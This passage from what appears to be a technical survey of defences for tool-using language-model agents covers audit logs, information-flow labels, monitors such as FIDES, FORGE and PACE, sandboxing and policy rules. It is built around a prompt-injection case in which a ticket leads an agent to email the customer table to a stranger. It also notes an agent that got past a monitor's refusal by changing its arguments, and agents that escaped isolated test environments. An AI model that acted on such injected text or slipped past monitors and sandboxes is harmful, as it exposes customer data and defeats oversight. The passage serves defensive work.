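A competent intruder will recompute the hashes or remove entries from the end of the log. Because the hash function is public, anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. Removing the final entry requires no computation, because h₂ does not depend on e₃. Detecting either change requires a copy of h₃ that the intruder couldn't reach.

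*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, deals with this by periodically signing the latest hash or depositing it with a separate trusted service. The interval between deposits determines how much of the log an intruder can rewrite. If the support company deposits a hash every hour and the intruder arrives at 14:40, the intruder can change everything logged since 14:00, including the record of the email sent at 14:02. Signing helps only if the intruder can't use the signing key, so the key shouldn't be on the machine that writes the log.

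The company itself may also want to rewrite its log, for example if a customer sues. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if it keeps the append-only log itself. A timestamping authority or a public transparency log can hold the log's hash instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their hash on a public blockchain, which they recommend for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

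The recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in the paper's own tests, with no false alarms. This is expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the implementation, roughly 1,500 lines of code, works. The overhead figures are more useful to a buyer. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and depositing a hash after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

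### What a genuine log leaves out

Suppose the log of the theft is intact. It accurately records that a support worker asked the agent to deal with ticket 812, that the agent read the ticket and looked up an address, and that it sent an email. An honest customer's request to send a replacement to a new address could leave the same entries. The log has no field for whether the agent should have treated a paragraph in the ticket as an instruction, so an investigator has to read the ticket and decide.

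Hash chains have the same gap when engineers apply them to the documents an agent reads. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) chains together the successive versions of a company's policies, so that an auditor can see if someone silently edited one or backdated its approval. It excludes the case where a reviewer approves false information and the chain preserves the bad policy.

A log can also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for completeness. Their recorder protects the events that reach it, but once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can guarantee that new entries are accurate. A log of tool calls would also have missed the blind copies that the altered Postmark server sent, because the agent never requested them.

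Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured some of these gaps in *AGATE*, a monitor that records and checks an agent's actions. The researchers had listed 376 steps they expected to see across 53 test scenarios. The monitor recorded 334 of them on one agent platform and 328 on another. It missed the rest partly because it couldn't see some network traffic and partly because a policy had refused some calls. On a third platform, one effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had reported finishing, and the monitor didn't record it.

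Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the history of 63 scenarios from stored events and compared it with the history the monitor had assembled live. The two histories matched for every scenario on both platforms. They say this shows that the stored evidence is consistent, but not that it is complete or true.

### Privacy and storage

A log of full prompts and responses is a second copy of the company's customer data, often kept longer than the first and read by different people. Redaction reduces this risk but can remove the information the log was meant to preserve. In the example entry, the software replaced both addresses with placeholders because both are personal data. This protected the customer but also erased the attacker's address, the detail an investigator would most want.

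Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents instead. The chain holds only a fixed-size record with a hash of the contents. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The system arranges each batch's hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. To check that an event belongs to a batch of 100, the auditor needs about seven hashes rather than the whole log. This selective disclosure depends on cooperation, however, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it.

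Full tool responses take up far more space than the 512 bytes that the recorder adds, because one warehouse query can return thousands of rows. Errico and colleagues suggest keeping recent entries in fast storage, archiving older ones, and retaining summaries rather than every low-level event, but they give no measurements. Keeping only summaries is risky because an attack may be discovered months later, and a summary written before anyone suspected it is likely to omit the relevant detail. Security teams can also generate alerts from the log while the agent works, but an alert about an email that has already been sent comes too late to stop it.

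### Labels and the test at the point of sending

To stop the email, software needs information about the data before the call runs. The method comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s, and attaches two labels to each value. The integrity label records whether the value came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which data is trusted or untrusted and public or secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer confidentiality label, the set of people authorised to read the value.

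When software combines two values, the result inherits the stricter label of each kind. If z comes from x and y, then

- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Combining a document that Ana and Ben may read with one that Ben and Carl may read gives a result that only Ben may read. If any input is untrusted, the whole result is untrusted.

In the forwarded-message theft, customer 2207 has sent the company a message that a stranger wrote. The labels would be:

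| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the ticket | Untrusted | Support staff, customer 2207 |
| Postal address from the warehouse | Trusted | Support staff, customer 2207 |
| Email body that draws on both | Untrusted | Support staff, customer 2207 |
| Recipient copied from the ticket | Untrusted | Support staff, customer 2207 |

The email tool could reasonably allow a call only if the recipient is on the body's list of readers and the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. This test would block the theft because the attacker isn't on that list and the address came from the untrusted ticket. As with a narrow token, nobody has to recognise the hostile paragraph. A legitimate reply to the address in the customer's account would still be allowed.

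Costa and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which an agent may not email an external address if its context contains any untrusted data. This rule also stops the theft, but the support agent reads untrusted text every time it opens a ticket, so it could never email a reply to a customer.

Even the less strict test blocks some legitimate work. For example, the agent may need to send the customer's address to a courier who isn't among its permitted readers. Somebody then has to authorise the disclosure, which is called declassification. The equivalent step for integrity is endorsement, which marks an untrusted value as safe to act on. An order number is a good candidate for endorsement because a whole number can't contain an instruction, though it can still be the wrong number.

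Someone must also assign the original labels. Labelling a whole data warehouse as trusted would include untrusted text, such as a column of delivery notes typed by customers. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their design isn't meant to stop tool poisoning.

### Tracking labels through a language model

In an ordinary program, software can trace a total back to the numbers that produced it. A language model reads its whole context, and there is no reliable way to tell which parts influenced a given word. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. Under that assumption, once the model reads an untrusted ticket or a confidential record, all its later output in that session counts as untrusted or confidential too.

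Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023 to get around this. One model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no access to tools. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems in this area, build on the pattern.

Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, and others designed CaMeL in 2025. It separates the plan from the data. A model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and software then runs the program and checks each tool call against the origin of the data in it. For the support agent the program might look like this, with invented function names:

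```python
ticket = read_ticket(812)
order  = extract(ticket, "order number", type=int)
status = query_order(order)
send_email(to=account_email(812), body=status)
```

The program is written before the ticket is read, so the ticket can't add a line to it. The ticket can only affect the value of `order`, and the software records that this value came from an untrusted source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the choice of Python because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data may flow.

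FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time.

1. A tool returns a result with its labels attached.
2. If the result would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential, software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, and software fills in the value and its labels.
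4. If the model needs a fact from the variable, a quarantined model reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no.
5. Before any consequential call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Both designs work best when the user's request specifies what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data. A request to complete the tasks due today on a to-do list is data dependent, because the planner can't choose its tools until it has read the list. "Deal with this ticket" is also data dependent. The quarantined model can report that the ticket concerns a missing parcel by choosing from a list of categories, but someone has to define those categories in advance.

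With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own. The variables mainly preserve utility when the checks are on. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced utility by 6.3%.

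The formal guarantee covers explicit secrecy, which means that labels follow data the agent copies or transforms but don't track everything an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent emails an outsider only when a customer's account is overdue, the email reveals that the account is overdue even if its text is harmless. Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules on which actions the agent may take, is enough to stop most practical injection attacks.

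### A comparison on AgentDojo

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested two label policies under the same conditions. Their monitor, FORGE, sits outside the agent and keeps a graph of its messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Before a call runs, FORGE works backwards through the graph and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. For the support agent, part of a policy might read as follows, where `:-` means "if" and commas mean "and":

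```
Untrusted(e) :- FromTicket(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Untrusted(f).
Deny(a)      :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Confidential(a).
```

The middle line passes the label along a chain of events of any length. The monitor checks the graph before each call, and an investigator can read the same graph later. Like other systems, FORGE cautiously assumes that any message a language model had received may have influenced its output, so it links each output to all of those messages.

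Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent with no defence and with each of three defences: a tool filter, FIDES's policy and their own policy. The tool filter uses a language model to select the tools the agent may use, based on the user's request. FIDES's policy forbids consequential tool calls once the context contains untrusted content, and forbids sending confidential data to people not permitted to see it. Their own policy checks whether the user requested each action's effect and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source, so it can permit an email even after the agent has read untrusted content.

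They tested each set-up with and without a simple prompt defence that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results. Each of the eight combinations went through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs.

They also counted attack success in two ways. AgentDojo's own score treats some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's tool calls, even when the monitor blocks them. Their "effect" score counts such an attack as a failure if the monitor blocked every call towards the attacker's goal. With the repeated request, the averages were:

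| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success (AgentDojo's score) | Attack success (effect score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Palumbo and colleagues' policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Without the repeated request, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 25.2% of the time, and the label policies still had the lowest attack success rates. The few attacks that still succeeded on the effect score involved what the agent wrote in its final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

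The two label policies are about equally secure here, and their effect scores differ by no more than the variation from round to round, but their usefulness differs by 29.3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the choice of rule matters more than the presence of labels. It also fits the support example, where the strict rule stops the agent from answering anyone.

The tool filter deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it reduced successful attacks from about 134 in each round to about 29 without using labels. Palumbo and colleagues' policy reduced them further, to about nine on AgentDojo's score or two on the effect score, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks was 10.9 percentage points lower than with the filter. A bank might accept that tradeoff, while a company whose agent drafts meeting notes probably wouldn't. The filter can't stop an attack that uses the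 same tools as the task, as the forwarded-message theft does.

The FIDES row gives results for the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the variables that Costa and colleagues use to keep untrusted text out of the context. It therefore doesn't measure the usefulness of FIDES as a whole. The experiment also used only one fairly old model and one stock attack, and Palumbo and colleagues wrote the policy that did best. They guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy, provided it intercepts every relevant action and records the dependencies correctly, but it will still allow any unsafe action that the policy permits.

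Their policy raised the median running time by about 6%, but the mean rose by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Most runs therefore barely slowed down, while some slowed down a lot. Refusals add to the delay because the agent makes more model calls after each one.

### Searching for copied text

AGATE compares text, so it does not have to track labels through a model. When the agent reads a file or web page, the monitor stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the content. When the agent later makes a call that crosses a protected boundary, the monitor checks the call's arguments for the same stretches. It separately checks whether the operator or the user authorised the call. An approval applies to the exact arguments and expires after 30 minutes by default.

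Legitimate work involves a lot of copying, which can trigger refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and six contained at least one refusal. Of the eight refusals, five came from legitimate reuse of content, two came from files that happened to share a name with something on the monitor's list, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. These are frequent interruptions for an agent that only processes files, but they don't show how often tasks failed, because an agent may recover from a refusal and the researchers did not measure task failures.

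The method also misses text that has been rewritten or translated, because it no longer matches the original. In one test, the monitor refused a call, the agent changed the arguments, and the new call went through. Changing the comparison to catch more rewording would presumably produce more false refusals.

AGATE was tested on two platforms in 12 scenarios involving business tools, but the comparison can't show how many attacks it prevented. On the platform where AGATE could block calls, the agent called the attacker's intended tool and recipient in two scenarios, and one of those calls was legitimate. On the platform where AGATE could only raise a flag, the agent made such calls in all 12. But only the second platform received an instruction that brought the scenario's content into the agent's context.

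### Comparing the call with the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks on each tool call. The path check tests whether untrusted or protected data could have influenced an unsafe effect, and looks for a way to cut the connection. The effect check tests whether the user's own request authorised what the call would do. A third component, boundary adaptation, can repair a call at the last moment.

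They tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same test cases with the components switched on and off. The table gives the results for AgentDojo and for AgentDyn, another benchmark of tool-using agents.

| Components on | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
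| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Effect check and adaptation | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped every attack, but it also blocked nearly all the work. The strict label rule had the same problem in a different system and on a different model. The effect check was almost as secure and blocked much less work. Adding the path check to the effect check and the adaptation step changed little. Li and colleagues concede that this test did not demonstrate a security benefit specific to the full combination.

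The complete PACE system looks better on the full benchmarks. Against the most successful group of attacks for each of three models, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 48.0%, 99.8% and 100% to 0.0%, 5.1% and 8.1%, respectively. Utility fell by less than three percentage points. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, it is risky to rely on the three-point figure, because utility halved on the subset of AgentDyn tasks used in the component test.

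Li and colleagues ran CaMeL and FIDES themselves and got surprisingly bad results. CaMeL allowed 0.3%, 28.1% and 36.1% of AgentDojo attacks on the three models. On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing agents, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence. A defence that enforces fixed rules shouldn't normally make attacks more likely to succeed, so the explanation may lie in how the researchers adapted the systems to the benchmarks or wrote their policies. The results are therefore weak evidence against the original designs, but they suggest that a label system's performance depends heavily on who sets it up.

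Li and colleagues proved that a certified version of PACE keeps untrusted and protected data apart from unsafe effects, within the connections its graph represents, but they tested a different version. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, and can repair a call without checking it again, and the proof covers neither step. A small search for attacks adapted to the defence succeeded on none of 30 targets with PACE, against 21 of 30 without it, but Li and colleagues put the 95% interval for the true success rate with PACE at 0% to 11.4%.

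All of these monitors act before a call leaves the agent. FORGE cannot monitor network connections that code opens on its own, and labeling an email does not stop a server like the altered Postmark one from copying the message after legitimately receiving it.

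## Sandboxing of tools and the servers that run them

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system, or a layer beneath it, controls which files, network addresses and other resources a program can reach. Sandboxing a server restricts what its code can do after it receives a tool call, which a monitor that checks tool calls can't observe. The limits apply to everything the program tries to do, so the sandbox doesn't need to recognise an attack.

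A locally installed server needs a sandbox because desktop operating systems grant most access by user account. The email server runs under the support worker's account, so it can open whatever the worker can, including the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, even though it doesn't need them to send email.

### Three programs on one laptop

Suppose the company runs its support agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Three kinds of code then run on the laptop: the email server, which a stranger wrote; any code the agent writes for itself, such as a script to total last month's refunds; and Claude Code, with its built-in tools for reading and editing files.

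Turning on a sandbox may confine only one of these. Anthropic documents a built-in sandbox for Claude Code that is off by default and covers shell commands and the processes they start. Local MCP servers still run outside it with the user's full access, so the company could enable it without reducing the danger from the stranger's email server. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which is still a beta research preview and can wrap either a single server or the whole of Claude Code.

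| Code on the laptop | Built-in sandbox | Runtime around the email server | Runtime around Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script the agent writes | Confined | Not confined | Confined |
| Local email server | Not confined | Confined | Confined |
| Claude Code's file tools | Not confined | Not confined | Confined |

The option in the last column puts everything in one sandbox, so although it looks best, it lets the email server reach whatever the agent can reach. That includes Claude Code's settings folder, which the session needs to write to. Anthropic warns that a session with this access could add a server or a permission rule that takes effect outside the sandbox at the next launch, unless someone blocks those paths. Giving the email server its own sandbox is more work, but the server needs only its program files, one key and a connection to the mail provider.

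### Files

The default settings of current coding agents restrict writing to files much more than reading them. With its built-in sandbox on, Claude Code lets commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) describes a similar default mode for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can read files almost anywhere, can write only in the workspace and has no internet access.

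Allowing reads across the disk is a practical compromise, since a build tool may need libraries from many places. Secrecy then depends on the network boundary. A script that can read the SSH keys does no harm if it cannot send them anywhere, but a user who opens the network without also restricting reads removes the main protection.

Some files inside the working folder also need protection. Git, the version-control program, can run scripts called hooks when a developer saves or merges work. If a confined command writes a hook, the developer's own Git may run it later, outside the sandbox. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, therefore doesn't even let the agent request permission to write to the `.git` folder. Claude Code blocks writes to hooks, to shell startup files and to `.mcp.json`, which lists servers for it to launch.

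The same rule can protect different files on different operating systems. On macOS, the sandbox runtime checks whether a file is protected whenever a program tries to write to it. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a project that the agent downloads during the session.

### Network routes

On Linux, Claude Code runs each confined command in a network namespace, a private view of the network with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system blocks direct outside connections. In both cases, commands can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new host.

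Wiesen's description of the Windows version of Codex shows why the operating system has to enforce network restrictions. His first prototype set environment variables that pointed web traffic at a dead address, and placed dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped ordinary tools from connecting, but a program that ignored the variables or opened a connection directly could still reach the network, and Wiesen calls the restriction "advisory". The final design runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses a firewall rule to block that account's outbound traffic. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the first design had tried to avoid.

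Enforcing a sandbox's network limits can block approved connections. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so a sandboxed script can't query the company's data warehouse directly even if the warehouse is on the approved list. The user can exempt the script from the sandbox, but the script then has full access to the laptop, and the agent can edit it if it is in the working folder.

Data can also be stolen through an approved host. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's may create this risk, because anyone can open an account there. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the host's name but not what the program sends. The program supplies that name, and a hostile program may be able to falsify it. Companies that need a stronger guarantee have to run a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

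The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could change the system to gain network access.

### Credentials and environment variables

A program usually inherits the environment variables of whatever launched it, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to hide from commands. It restricts only the files and variables that the user names, and the user can either block a secret or mask it.

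1. The confined command sees a random placeholder instead of the key.
2. The command puts the placeholder in a request, as it would the real key.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request, checks the destination and substitutes the real key.
4. The service receives a valid request, and the command never holds the key.

A hostile script can't copy a key that is hidden from it, but it can still use the key, because the proxy adds it to any request the script sends to an approved destination. If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a particular key, the proxy substitutes it in requests to every host on the allowed list.

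OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar arrangement, in which a broker outside the environment adds credentials to approved requests. A secret stored in a vault is still exposed if it is copied into the sandbox, because code the agent writes can read it there. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. A proxy attaches the token only after checking what the agent is doing, for example that it is pushing only to the configured branch.

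The company would pass the email server only the mail provider's key. A malicious server could then misuse or leak that key, but not the cloud passwords and database keys in the worker's environment.

### System calls, processor time and memory

Programs use system calls to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, perform tasks such as opening a file or starting a process. A bug in the kernel's handling of any call the sandbox allows might let the program escape. On Linux, seccomp filters block calls that a program has no reason to make. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists seccomp as part of the default Linux sandbox for Codex. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine communicate. This matters because Docker, the most widely used container software, accepts commands through such a socket, and a confined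 program that can reach it effectively controls the whole machine.

Another approach is to put a substitute kernel between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for Claude.ai (Willison, 2026), handles most system calls itself, so the code inside it has much less contact with the real kernel.

Quotas on processor time and memory protect availability. They keep a faulty email server from using up the laptop's memory and bringing down everything else on it, so only the server slows down or stops. Quotas don't protect secrets, because reading a key and sending it out takes almost no computing power.

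### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

Engineers can create these boundaries with three technologies, which differ mainly in how much the confined program shares with the host machine. The setup ratings below are Anthropic's.

| Technology | What it shares with the host | Setup effort | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel, installed programs and any readable files | Minimal to low | Some tools fail, including Docker and most database drivers |
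| Container | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Medium to high | Someone must maintain the image and the list of connected folders |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and any folders the user connects | High | It runs a second operating system |

A program in a container has its own view of files and processes but uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug can let it escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and escaping from one usually requires a flaw in the hypervisor, the layer that divides up the hardware. Docker Sandboxes provide this stronger separation for coding agents by running each one in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine meant to start quickly (Docker, 2026).

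The strongest boundary isn't always usable. Wiesen's team rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work on the developer's actual files with the developer's actual tools. Windows Sandbox is also missing from the Home editions of Windows. The team rejected AppContainer, a Windows restriction for applications whose needs are known in advance, because a coding agent may call almost any program. An email server is much closer to the kind of application AppContainer was made for, so AppContainer may suit it well.

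In many ordinary cases, which folders a user shares with the agent matters more than which sandboxing technology they use. If the user shares a project folder with write access, the agent can delete the project from inside a virtual machine as easily as from outside one.

Vendors publish more about convenience than about speed. Anthropic's comparison rates how hard each option is to set up but doesn't give running times or memory use. Wiesen says that setting file permissions on Windows can be slow for some folders but gives no figures. Vendors do report how often agents interrupt their users. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

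Those figures imply that 100 interruptions would fall to 16 at Anthropic and 60 at Cursor. The figures come from different products and probably count different things, and Anthropic doesn't explain its method. A large reduction is plausible, because an agent that can run tests freely inside a sandbox needs to ask for permission less often. The effect on security is less clear. Users who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully, as both companies hope, but they also have fewer chances to catch a mistake, and neither figure measures how many mistakes users used to catch at the prompts that were removed.

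### Local and remote sandboxes

A remote sandbox moves the agent's work off the user's laptop. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, it can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for instance to download private software libraries. It removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so code that the agent writes on a stranger's advice can't steal them. By default, the agent also works offline.

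A sandbox on a provider's machine keeps the laptop's files out of the agent's reach, but it may expose company data, because whatever the agent needs for the job has to be sent to that machine. Local sandboxes don't avoid this entirely, since the model usually runs in the cloud and any file the agent reads goes to the model's provider.

A company's sandbox and firewall control less when an MCP server is remote. For agents built on its platform, OpenAI distinguishes tool connections that start in the customer's environment from those that start in OpenAI's own service. A firewall around the customer's sandbox controls only the first kind. If the support agent's email server is remote and OpenAI's service connects to it, the message never crosses the company's firewall. The company also can't sandbox the remote server's code, because it runs on the server operator's machine.

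People who use remote servers still need a local sandbox, because many of them connect through a small program on their own machine. Errico and colleagues cite a flaw in one such program, `mcp-remote`, which had more than 437,000 downloads. The flaw let a malicious remote server run code on the computer of anyone who connected to it.

### What confinement would do to 24 known flaws

A server can be dangerous because of bugs, even if nobody wrote or altered it to do harm. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the public catalogue of software flaws for entries about MCP from January 2025 to February 2026. They found 119 records, many of them about unrelated technologies with the same initials, and kept 24 after checking. Fourteen of these are rated Critical in severity and seven High.

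Three types of flaw make up two thirds of the cases. In command injection, a program inserts an outsider's text into a system command, which can let the outsider run commands of their own. In path traversal, a file name points outside the folder the program is supposed to stay in. In remote code execution, an attacker can make the program run code of their choosing. He and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines for servers that handle sensitive operations, but they didn't test them, so the last column below is a judgement based on the type of flaw.

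| Type of flaw | Cases | What confining the affected program would do |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | Limit what the attacker's commands can reach |
| Path traversal | 5 | Limit which files the attacker can reach |
| Remote code execution | 4 | Limit what the attacker's code can reach |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | Limit some of the damage, but not supply the missing check |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a server on the user's machine) | 2 | Little, because the attacker uses the server's own tools |
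| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in the application's window) | 1 | Little for data already in the application |
| Shared secret written into the code | 1 | Nothing, because outsiders can already read the secret |
| Input that makes a text search run almost endlessly | 1 | A processor quota protects the machine, but the server still stalls |
| Other | 1 | Unclear |

Confinement would therefore reduce the damage in at least 16 of the 24 cases, though it would fix none of the bugs. For example, one of the three Critical flaws in Anthropic's own Git server let a caller work on files outside the single project to which the user had limited the server. An attacker would have found nothing else to open in a container that held only that project, but could have reached all of the company's projects if they were connected to the container.

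Which program has the flaw also matters. He and colleagues describe command injection and similar bugs as mainly a problem for servers, and access-control mistakes as more typical of clients, but their own list of cases doesn't really support this. Of the 16 flaws in the first three types, eight are in servers, six are in clients and two are in development kits. Six of the eight client flaws involve command injection or remote code execution. A company that confined only its servers would have no protection from those six.

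One of them was in Orval, a tool that generates client code from a written description of a web service. A malicious description could run commands on the developer's machine while Orval was generating the code, before anyone had started an MCP server.

The catalogue shows that widely used MCP software, including software from the protocol's creator, has had serious flaws of the kind that confinement limits. Its 24 disclosed flaws are too few to show how common each type is, and it omits bugs that developers fixed quietly.

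### The launcher is part of the boundary

The program that creates a sandbox runs outside it, usually with the user's full permissions. If an attacker can influence that program, the strength of the sandbox doesn't matter.

Docker's MCP gateway starts MCP servers in containers and passes calls to them. People use gateways like this largely to run servers they don't trust, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) records a flaw that let a malicious container image, when started, gain access to the host's files and run code on the host with full administrator rights. The victim had to use the attacker's image or a catalogue that included it. CERT-RENATER, the security team of the French research network, published a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Docker has fixed the flaw.

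An attacker could exploit an earlier flaw in the same gateway without escaping from a container, because the gateway passed on the attacker's requests. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes how a malicious website could operate the tools of any server behind the gateway when the gateway ran in one of its network modes. The default local mode was not vulnerable.

Launchers can also fail without an attacker. If the built-in sandbox in Claude Code can't start, because a component is missing or the machine runs native Windows, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. A user who has pre-approved a type of command to save time has also approved that second attempt, so it runs unconfined with no prompt. An administrator can close both gaps with a few settings:

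```json
{"sandbox": {
   "enabled": true,
   "failIfUnavailable": true,
   "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
   "filesystem": {"denyRead": ["~/.ssh"]}
}}
```

The second setting prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, and the third stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. The last hides the SSH keys from sandboxed commands. None of these settings affects the email server, which still needs its own sandbox.

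Even specialists make mistakes when sandboxing agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had reached real systems from test environments meant to be isolated.

### The hostile ticket with a sandbox in place

If the company has done all this properly, the email server runs in its own container with only its program files and the mail provider's key, and it can connect only to the mail provider. If the server's author then adds code to collect SSH keys and cloud passwords, the code finds none. If instructions in a ticket lead the agent to have the email server attach the worker's key file to a message, the server can't open the file.

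The original ticket instead contained instructions for the agent to export the customer table and email it to a stranger. The agent queries the warehouse through a permitted tool and passes the rows to the email server as the text of a message. The email server then sends the message to the mail provider, which its sandbox is designed to allow. The table leaves the company even though neither server has escaped its sandbox. Errico and colleagues similarly argue that network isolation gives limited protection if one agent can talk to several servers, because the agent can carry data between them.

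A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the altered Postmark server either, because the server needs access to Postmark to do its job, and the secret copy was part of an ordinary message it sent there. Blocking the connection would have prevented the theft, but it would also have stopped the server from sending any email.

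## Policy rules checked before each tool call

To stop the email that leaked the customer table, software has to compare the tool call with what the ticket requires before the call runs. A policy rule is a fixed test of this kind, applied by ordinary code.

The software that applies the rules, the monitor, works in four steps.

1. It intercepts the call after the model proposes it and before the client sends it.
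2. It gathers the facts that the rules refer to: the user, the tool, the arguments, and the earlier calls in the session.
3. It evaluates the rules against those facts.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, changes it, or escalates it to a person.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules of roughly the following form. These three would suit the support agent while it works on ticket 812:

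```
allow read_ticket      when id == 812
allow query_warehouse  when sql matches "^SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = [0-9]+$"
allow send_email       when to == account_email(812)
```

The monitor blocks any call that satisfies none of them.

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read ticket 812 | Allow, under the first rule |
| Query the status of order 4471 | Allow, under the second rule |
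| Email the status to the account's address | Allow, under the third rule |
| Query the whole customer table | Block, because the query doesn't fit the pattern |
| Email an address given in the ticket | Block, because it isn't the account's address |
| Email the courier about the parcel | Block, although the call is honest |

The last row shows a drawback of using a simple rule. The company could have the monitor escalate any email addressed to the courier to the support worker, who would decide whether to send it. A rule can also change a call, for instance by cutting a request from 1,000 rows to 10.

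A rule's security depends on its details. In the second rule, the symbols `^` and `$` require the whole query to fit the pattern. Without them, an attacker could add a second command after the harmless one. Even with them, the rule accepts any order number, including another customer's, so the company would still want a token limited to this customer's records.

### Where the check has to sit

The rules protect only against calls that reach the monitor, and it is hard to show that every call does. For *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a monitor into the kernel of an experimental operating system and listed 59 paths by which an agent could reach the rest of the system. Six of those paths reached protected resources without passing the monitor. In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed that the monitor covered all 123 paths, but withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test.

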